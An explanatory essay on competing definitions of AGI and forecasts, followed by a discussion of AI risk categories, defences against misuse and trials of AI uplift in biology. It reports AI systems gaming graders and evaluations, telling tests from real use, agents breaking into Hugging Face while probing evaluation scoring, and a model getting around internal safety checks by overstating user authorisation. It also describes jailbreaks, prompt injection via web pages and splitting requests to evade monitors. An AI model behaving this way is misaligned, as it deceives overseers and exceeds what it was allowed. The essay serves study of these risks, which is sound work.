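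OpenAI changed some of Astra's reported figures around the launch. Live Science reports that an advance draft for journalists gave its ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the live site gave 99.9%. OpenAI also changed the reported rate at which Astra makes things up from 4.2% to 2.0%, and then back again. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, attribute such changes to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. ARC Prize lists 98.6% for Astra at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% two settings lower, so both ARC-AGI-3 scores are genuine results and OpenAI published the better one. The difference between them is too small to affect any of the verdicts.

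### The argument that general intelligence is already here

Seven months before Astra's release, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that language models were already AGI. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin a computer scientist, Leon Bergen a linguist and David Danks a researcher on data science and policy. Erika Johnson, who summarised the comment for their university, sets out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

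- General intelligence means breadth across domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, together with strong performance within them.
- It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or has mastered everything, and people still count as generally intelligent.
- There is no single decisive test of it in people. We judge by accumulating evidence, and should judge machines in the same way.
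- Current language models supply enough of that evidence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study at the same university in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third for general intelligence would exclude nearly all humans.

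The evidence for that top tier has since grown. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If mathematicians confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the proof will be the kind of discovery the superhuman tier describes, though a human mathematician contributed and the model was not Astra.

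Chen and colleagues also answer some familiar objections. They argue that making things up doesn't rule out intelligence in language models, since people have false memories and biases. They say the same of lacking a body, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice, and no one doubted his intelligence. They think greater autonomy makes a system more consequential without making it more intelligent. They also think the demands for perfect reliability, instant learning or profitability come from industry, and that we don't make them of individual people.

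The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment treats "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same. The difference matters because AGI is also a goal that companies have defined in their own ways. A reader could accept that Claude or ChatGPT has general intelligence as Chen and colleagues describe it and still deny that either one meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

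Henry Molaison, one of the most studied patients in neuroscience, illustrates the difference. After a brain operation in 1953, he could not form lasting memories of new events, yet he held conversations and scored above average on an intelligence test. It would be odd to say he had lost his general intelligence. But he needed care for the rest of his life and could not have managed a project for a month. Chen and colleagues' argument works well for the kind of intelligence Molaison kept. It doesn't show that a model can take over someone's job, and they don't claim that it does.

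### Reliability, learning on the job and open-ended work

The main objections to calling present systems AGI concern how they perform after the test. Reliability has improved but is hard to measure. OpenAI's internal tests put Astra's rate of making things up at 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis found rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both sets of results show progress, but they are so far apart that the tests can't be measuring the same thing. Chen and colleagues reply that people also make mistakes, which is correct but doesn't address how often the mistakes occur or whether anyone can predict them. A manager soon learns which of an employee's figures to check, but this is harder with a system that can solve a research problem and then invent a reference.

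Even researchers who expect AGI soon tend to name learning on the job as a weakness of current models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in April 2026 that models still don't update their knowledge when they are given new information, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also named memory and inconsistent reasoning as unsolved problems. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, objects to how much data models need to learn in the first place. He expects a truly intelligent system to have read far less than a person and to learn much better from it. His objection is close to Chollet's view and concerns the training that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count.

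Open-ended work is difficult partly because nobody states the goal in full. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". This is only an illustration, since it involved a single errand and GPT-5.6 is Astra's predecessor. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

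The newer GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have the same difficulty to a greater degree. OpenAI released it in November, after abandoning the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves very hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it is good at producing what an automated grader would reward, which may not be what the user meant. He is one reviewer, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. If he is right, rising mathematics scores are weak evidence that a system can handle a vague request unsupervised.

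Some of these disagreements would disappear if people stopped using the word. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested testing whether a dispute is verbal by having both sides state their views without the contested term. Marcus and OpenAI would still disagree, because they expect different things of Astra on untidy real tasks, and a trial could show who is right. Chen and colleagues would have much less to argue about with a sceptic who was using the charter's definition, since both could agree that models reason well in many fields and that companies can't yet hand most jobs over to them.

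### Whether to drop the term

In a 2025 position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that using the term as a goal does harm. It creates an illusion of consensus, because people who want quite different things appear to be working towards the same one. It also lets researchers put off hard decisions about what a system is for by assuming that a general system will be good for everything. A laboratory building AGI doesn't have to say what success would look like, which would be easier to specify if the goal were to reduce a hospital's medication errors. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing several specific goals and giving other disciplines and the communities that AI affects a larger role in choosing them.

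*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that better wording is less likely to help. An "imaginary" here is a shared picture of the future, in this case one where AGI is the next stage of human progress and the companies building it are its natural stewards. The paper describes this picture as built into the debate itself, which makes it very hard to challenge in the terms everyone already uses. If it were only a communication strategy, regulators could address it by requiring companies to describe the risks differently.

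*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains why more evidence doesn't end the argument. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term such as "art" or "democracy" that both describes and praises. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about such a term, even when they agree on the facts, because they value different things. AGI has several of the features Gallie described: calling a system generally intelligent is a kind of praise, the idea has many parts, and the rival camps know that others use it differently. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a common example from which the concept derives, and the paper leaves open whether they do. A person might be that example, but Goertzel and Pennachin, like Majumdar, refused to take the human level as the standard, which suggests that the rivals don't fully agree even on this.

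The comparison with democracy has limits, because scientists have ended some arguments over words by decree, as astronomers did when they redefined "planet" in 2006 and excluded Pluto. A standards body could do the same for AGI. The paper argues that such a standard would still reflect somebody's values and interests, so the important questions are who writes it, who certifies that a system has met it, and who may change it. In September, OpenAI's president made the announcement, a supplier endorsed it, and no outside body was responsible for checking it.

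A good argument against dropping the term is that a vague word can still be useful. Governments try to reduce poverty although economists use several poverty lines, and this works because economists state which line they used for each statistic. The term "AGI" also helped research. Musser describes it as a banner for researchers whose aim was then out of favour. A more exact name might have excluded many of them.

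*Definitional alignment* supports a version of this reply by separating the purposes a definition can serve. Researchers who only need a common vocabulary can tolerate vagueness, and a government that wants an early warning should accept some false alarms. A payment, a legal duty or a public ruling that AGI has arrived needs a test on which independent judges would agree. "AGI" can therefore name a research programme or be a reason to start planning, but a law that took effect "when AGI is achieved" would invite the kind of dispute that OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract to avoid. Developers can often make decisions about risk without the term. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, without having to decide whether it was AGI.

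The same problem arises with the word "superintelligence". On 22 November, two days after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista notes that he didn't say which model he meant. Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves everywhere without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was thinking of the hardest thing an AI system had done, and LeCun of an ordinary thing AI still couldn't do. Brockman and Walsh had differed in much the same way in September.

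### How the definition changes the forecast

Forecasts of AGI vary by decades, partly because the questions are worded differently. In July 2026, the forecast for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028. That question requires one system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old Atari game. The site's forecast for a stricter definition, which also requires the system to assemble a model car, was October 2032. Both forecasts are from the same day, with roughly 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, so most of the four-year gap probably comes from the difference in what the system has to do.

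In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts using a stricter definition, which requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median estimate of the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80%. Assuming it does, the median arrival date was 2050. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the experts would not consider AGI more likely than not until after 2050.

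| Forecast | What the system must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a few set tests ("weakly general AI") | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

The 22-year gap between the top and bottom rows may not be due only to the different definitions. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to take part, whereas the institute recruited its panel. The Metaculus figures are also a few months newer and have no condition about 2100.

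An older survey of AI researchers, cited in *Definitional alignment*, better shows how much wording alone can matter. The researchers gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and even odds of the full automation of labour by 2116. A job is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Both forecasts predate the models of 2026 and are probably out of date, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat any one date as the expert view on AGI.

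Individual forecasts have moved quickly. In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, but in October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it could be two to three, according to Tom's Guide. He has admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, so his numbers are harder to take as plain predictions. By 19 November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought even superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, decades before the date the institute's median expert gave for AGI.

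Financial markets provide another kind of forecast. Halperin argues that investors who expected AI to cause an economic boom would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation) by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. If growth reached the 10% that some AI executives talk about, real rates would be near 10% too. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and that Astra's release added little. She also cites a finding by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT that long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. Investors evidently don't expect AGI in the charter's sense to transform the economy soon. This doesn't affect whether Chen and colleagues are right, because a system can meet their definition of general intelligence without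 raising growth.

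## What counts as misuse and why it is separated from other dangers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. It sorts the dangers into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse is separate because the adversary is a person, and stopping a determined person takes different measures from correcting a faulty machine.

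The plan is for AGI, but its four areas apply equally well to AI in general. For example, a fraudster who uses an ordinary voice generator to imitate someone's daughter on the phone is committing misuse.

### The four risk areas

Suppose that a city loses its electricity and an AI system had something to do with it. Depending on what happened, the power cut could belong to any of the four areas:

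- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A hacker gets a model to help break into the grid's control software, although its developer forbids this.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system itself knowingly acts against what its developer intended. A system that runs the grid has learned that good reports earn it more freedom, so it hides faults from the engineers until the network fails.
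- **Mistake:** the AI system causes harm without knowing that its output would do so. The system overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance, which is Shah and colleagues' own example.
- **Structural risk:** the harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. Competing power companies let their systems trim spare capacity to keep prices down, and on the first very cold night there isn't enough left.

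Shah and colleagues sort the dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent, rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, because they wanted to group dangers that respond to similar defences. In misuse, the user has bad intent, and in misalignment, the AI system does. In the other two areas nobody does, and the harm comes from the complexity of the world or from people's incentives and culture. They say one event can belong to several of these areas or to none.

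In the definition of misalignment, "knowingly" broadly covers any harm whose cause someone could in principle find inside the system or its training, even if the system couldn't put the cause into words. By this standard, a lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned, because part of the model responds to the applicants' minority status. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a model that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. That is a mistake, because what makes the joke hurtful lies outside the system. If the user had mentioned the funeral, the same joke could count as misalignment.

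Mistakes and structural risks differ mainly in how long they take to develop. A mistake comes from a short series of outputs, such as the commands that overload the line, while a structural risk builds up slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to respond.

### Why an obedient system is still open to misuse

A system that did exactly what its users asked would never act against them, but it would also help users who wanted to commit fraud. Shah and colleagues therefore define misalignment by the developer's intentions, not the user's. A system that followed its developer perfectly would refuse any request it recognised as harmful, if the developer had told it to.

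Even that system would be open to misuse, because it can't always recognise a harmful request. Many capabilities are dual use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. An engineer checking a company's software for weaknesses might type exactly the same question as an attacker looking for a way in. Someone could also steal the model and retrain it until it no longer refused anything.

Anthropic draws the line slightly differently, counting "cooperation with misuse" as misaligned behaviour, along with deception, in the tests it reported in June 2026. The two approaches are compatible, because misuse describes what the person does and misalignment describes what the system does. If a model recognises that a user is planning a fraud and helps anyway, against its developer's intentions, the case involves both, but if the user fools the model with a convincing story, it involves only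 misuse.

The division matters because a remedy for one danger can be useless against another, or even make it worse.

| Area | Who has bad intent | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | Keeping malicious people away from dangerous capabilities |
| Misalignment | The AI system | Better supervision in training, and limits on what the system can do |
| Mistakes | Nobody | Testing, safety checks and more capable systems |
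| Structural risks | Nobody | Shared norms, laws and institutions |

Checking customers' identities can keep out some criminals but does not stop a system from deceiving honest customers. Shah and colleagues want developers to address misalignment by supervising training more closely. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge, who might otherwise miss them. They would also restrict what the finished model can access and monitor what it does, in case it is still misaligned. Making a system more capable tends to reduce mistakes, but it also makes the system more useful to malicious users.

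Shah and colleagues' plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out structural risks because most need a tailor-made solution that a single developer can't provide. They leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from them much less likely. A power station built to withstand saboteurs should also withstand most mistakes. They name two settings where a mistake could still plausibly do severe harm. One is military use, where competition pushes armies to use systems before they are ready. The other is research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone, including the AI system, understands the danger.

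### Accidents, misuse and structure

The split between accidents and misuse is older, and was already the usual one when Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that it looks only at the last step before the harm, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in an unintended way. Allan Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and is one of Shah's co-authors.

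Their main example is the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better software alone would not have removed that pressure.

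Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which means asking whether changing one person's behaviour would have made much difference to the risk. If not, the cause lies in the situation. They compare looking for such a cause to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set it off. They also mention the argument that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, although nobody misused them and the trains ran as intended. According to this argument, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

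In this older scheme, an accident is any harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, so the term covers both mistakes and misalignment. That was adequate when the standard example was a car that misread the road, because testing will usually expose that kind of mistake. But a system that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which is a good reason to treat misalignment separately from mistakes.

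More than 100 experts contributed to the international report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It groups the risks of AI into three categories. Malicious use includes scams and blackmail, political manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI. The report covers two of them, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

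| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Accidents | Misalignment | Malfunctions (loss of control) |
| Accidents | Mistakes | Malfunctions (reliability) |
| Structure | Structural risks | Systemic risks |

The bottom row is only a rough match. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI might help a state find an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles, which would tempt both sides to strike first in a crisis. That is a structural risk, but it could arise from a single military system, without widespread use of AI. The word "systemic" can also mislead, because the EU's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A terrorist's use of such a model could count as a systemic risk under the Act and as malicious use in the international report.

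All three schemes separate misuse from technical failure, but they define it differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count any unethical use of AI as misuse, with malicious use as the clearest case. The law blog Inside Privacy summarises the international report's category as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm. Only Shah and colleagues add that the use must go against the developer's intent.

### Defences against misuse

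Developers deal with many problems by releasing a product in stages and fixing what goes wrong. Shah and colleagues argue that this is not good enough for severe harm, because even the first case would be unacceptable. They recommend checking a model for dangerous capabilities before release and adding burdensome protections only if the model has them.

The developer first works out how a threat actor (a person, group or state that intends harm) could use the model. It then sets a threshold, the level of capability at which the model would make such an actor significantly more dangerous than existing tools do. Testers can't ask an amateur to build a biological weapon to see whether the model helps, so they use substitutes, such as a multiple-choice test on laboratory methods. They can also run an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a difficult task with an AI system than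 with other available means, such as a web search.

A model that fails these tests is reassuring only if the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. In one case that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times without changing the model itself, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. Developers therefore leave a safety margin below the threshold, although nobody has established how large it should be.

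If a model does have dangerous capabilities, the usual next step is refusal training. The developer shows the model examples of good refusals, or pairs of answers in which the harmless one is marked as better. The developer must avoid overdoing this, since a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. Researchers found that most of the training's effect comes from changes to the first few fragments of an answer, which may be why people keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse. Developers collect jailbreaks and train the model to resist them, but Shah and colleagues doubt that this can ever make a model fully resistant. A similar weakness in image recognition remains largely unsolved after a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers.

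Removing the dangerous knowledge altogether would be safer, and developers can try to do this by filtering it out of the training text or erasing it from the finished model. But filtering is expensive and inexact, and researchers disagree about whether erasing really removes the knowledge. Both methods could also harm useful work, because vaccine researchers need much of the same biology.

Monitoring catches some of what refusal training misses. A small program that needs little computing power checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger model or a person. The second check is needed because serious attempts are rare. Suppose that 10 of every million conversations are attempts at serious misuse, and that a monitor catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. It will flag about 10,000 conversations, of which only about 10 are real attempts. If the developer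 blocked them all, it would block about 1,000 harmless conversations for every real attempt it stopped.

A patient attacker can also divide a harmful project into small questions that each look innocent. Bengio and colleagues report that this sometimes still works. Detecting it requires keeping and comparing conversations over days or weeks, which reduces users' privacy. Anthropic decided in June 2026 to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

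Shah and colleagues suggest vetted access for capabilities that are too risky for the general public but valuable to specialists. Users would prove who they are and explain what they want the model for, though an independent researcher without a well-known employer may find it hard to prove good intentions. AI developers could also penalise attempts to evade monitoring. Shah and colleagues give the example of American banks, which have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. When customers began splitting up their payments to stay below the limit, lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime.

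None of these measures helps much if someone steals the weights, the model's trained parameters. A thief can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it where nobody is monitoring. Developers can reduce the danger by giving access to as few people as possible and by using hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs.

The remaining defence is to make society harder to attack. AI systems can help a power company find and repair weaknesses in its software before a hacker finds them, or help health authorities detect a new disease early in wastewater. This work protects people even when an attacker already has a capable model. It is also the only one of these defences that doesn't depend on every developer being careful. Shah and colleagues concede that if one developer protects its model and another doesn't, an attacker can switch to the less secure one.

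Using several defences together helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three defences each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get past all of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Developers therefore use "red teams" to attack the combined defences. Shah and colleagues would give these teams an advantage, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may spend far more time and effort than they can.

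### Two levels of access to the same model

Anthropic released one model under two names in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. The two differed only in their safeguards. When Fable's monitoring programs detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

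Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders for breaking its safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any request, but the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

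This caution also affected honest users, because Fable initially did not answer most questions about biology and chemistry, including those from people developing medicines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes safeguards that block fewer harmless requests and let every user look for weaknesses in source code. The two versions have identical weights, but direct access to Mythos still requires Anthropic's approval. According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain organisations in the United States. A well-meaning hospital in another country would have had to wait, so access did not depend only on intentions.

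OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, two days before the release, it classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

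Both companies were treating the danger mainly as misuse. Giving a trusted customer a version with fewer safeguards is reasonable only if the model is safe when trustworthy people use it, and would have made little sense if the main worry had been that the model would act against its developer.

### Cases that strain the definition

The phrase "against the developer's wishes" excludes harm done by the developer itself. If a company used its own model to spread lies before an election, this would not be misuse by Shah and colleagues' definition, and it would not fit their other areas either. The model would be doing what its developer intended, so it would be neither misaligned nor mistaken, and someone would clearly be at fault, which rules out a structural risk. The same is true of a government that uses a model to track down dissidents with the developer's approval. If the developer objected,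 the same harm to the dissidents would count as misuse.

The omission makes sense in a plan for what a developer can do, because vetting customers can't protect the public from the developer. But it makes the definition a poor basis for law, especially for anyone worried that those who control AI could use it to seize power. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "unethical use" covers these cases, but people then have to agree on what is unethical.

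The definition also requires an intention to cause harm, so breaking a company's rules isn't always misuse. For example, Anthropic's safeguards block attempts at "distillation", in which someone trains a competing model on Claude's answers. A competitor that did this only to make a cheaper product would be acting against the developer's wishes without intending any harm. Anthropic argues that distillation could spread powerful capabilities without safeguards, which is a fair concern, but it also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors.

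Sometimes the person who causes the harm isn't the user. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and a model that reads the page for an innocent customer may follow them and send the customer's files to a stranger. Read literally, one of Shah and colleagues' definitions would exclude this attack because it refers to a user who instructs the system to cause harm, while another includes it by referring to a human who deliberately uses the system. The broader wording is better because the adversary is still a person. Vetting customers would not stop this attack, since the customer has done nothing wrong.

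With open weights, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model outside the developer's control. A fraudster who ignores the developer's terms is still misusing the model, but most of the defences are gone, though the developer can still test the model before publishing it and society can still prepare. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where no one is monitoring. They also note considerable benefits, particularly for researchers and companies with little money.

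Open weights also show that identifying the adversary doesn't settle who is to blame. A developer might publish a model after its own tests had shown that criminals could use it to do great damage. The developer would not have wanted the damage but could have prevented it, and a court could reasonably hold both the negligent developer and the malicious criminal responsible. Competition may also have contributed, as it did when Uber's engineers switched off the brake.

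Shah and colleagues raise the case of a misaligned AI system that enlists a malicious person to help it copy its weights out of the developer's computers. Both the system and the person have bad intent. Shah and colleagues recommend using the defences against misuse and misalignment together, and leave open whether such combinations need defences of their own. Vetting customers would help little, because the most helpful accomplice would be an employee who already had access.

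A real incident tested the categories in a different way in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

This was not misuse, since no user had asked for harm and OpenAI had not wanted the attack. It could have been a mistake if the agents thought Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the exercise. METR's finding fits misalignment better, because a drive to discover how the scoring works is a cause inside the system, and Shah and colleagues' broad sense of "knowingly" covers such causes. Many agents acted together, which may also suggest a structural risk, but a single company was running all of them and was responsible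 for what they did.

Anthropic reached a similar view of such behaviour in September, when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 had occasionally got around safety checks within the company, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. By Shah and colleagues' definition this can still be misalignment, because a system can act against its developer's intentions while trying to please its user. Vetting users would not prevent this, because the user may be someone the developer meant to trust.

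## How general capability changes what a malicious person can do

People can also misuse narrow systems. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reported that a drug-discovery model could propose large numbers of toxic compounds instead. Lentzos's university presented the result as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs, in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022). Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm unreasonable, because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons.

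His reply points to how little the model changed. A compound designed on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it, and the model didn't supply the training, equipment or materials for that. Two of the researchers worked at a drug-discovery company, so they already knew how to use such a model and interpret its output. The model was also useful in only one field, and couldn't have helped anyone break into a computer network or write a fraudulent letter.

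General-purpose models can supply skills that a person lacks, carry out long pieces of work, and serve many purposes. Their capabilities also spread quickly. Within months of a new model's release, anyone can download one that is nearly as good.

### Skill

Few people want to commit mass murder, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that those who do rarely have deep expertise in biology. AI would weaken the protection this gives the public if it could supply the expertise. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into a working experiment.

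In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models ran without the usual safety classifiers, so a poor result can't be due to those safeguards.

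Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With numbers this small, the order of the groups means little. If one more person in the AI group had finished and one fewer in the other, the AI group would have led five to four. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chances of success at each task multiply. Someone with a 40% chance at each of three tasks would complete all three 6.4% of the time (0.4³).

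Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

They also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also consistent with AI having no effect or making success less likely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance. But the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, which suggests a modest benefit.

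One explanation is that laboratory work depends on technique that is hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they often gave "answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The research organisations SecureBio and the RAND Corporation later analysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent mistakes, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

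If poor manual skill was the main obstacle, a better model would change little, but if the main obstacle was wrong answers from the model, the result would already be out of date. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. No similar trial with models from 2026 is known.

Tests done on a computer show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants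 reported little difficulty getting information with potentially harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares these studies with earlier ones and shows a similar contrast. Two controlled studies from 2024 found no significant uplift. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it, but an eight-person laboratory trial by the company that year found no evidence of uplift. AI has so far helped people more with answers and plans than with experiments.

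### Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has to decide how to protect its models before trials like these can settle the question. It uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making existing chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the July 2026 document that reports its safety tests, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

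This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' result. As a precaution, a developer can treat a model as having a capability without proof that the model could guide an amateur through the whole process. Anthropic was also judging newer models. Even so, its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from June, describes limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, though Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty.

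CB-2 is about people who already have resources and expertise. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the question as whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that in a trial with the earlier Mythos Preview, no participant produced a plan that expert graders judged both credible and much improved by the model. It also lists the model's weaknesses, including needlessly complicated designs and difficulty telling workable approaches from unworkable ones.

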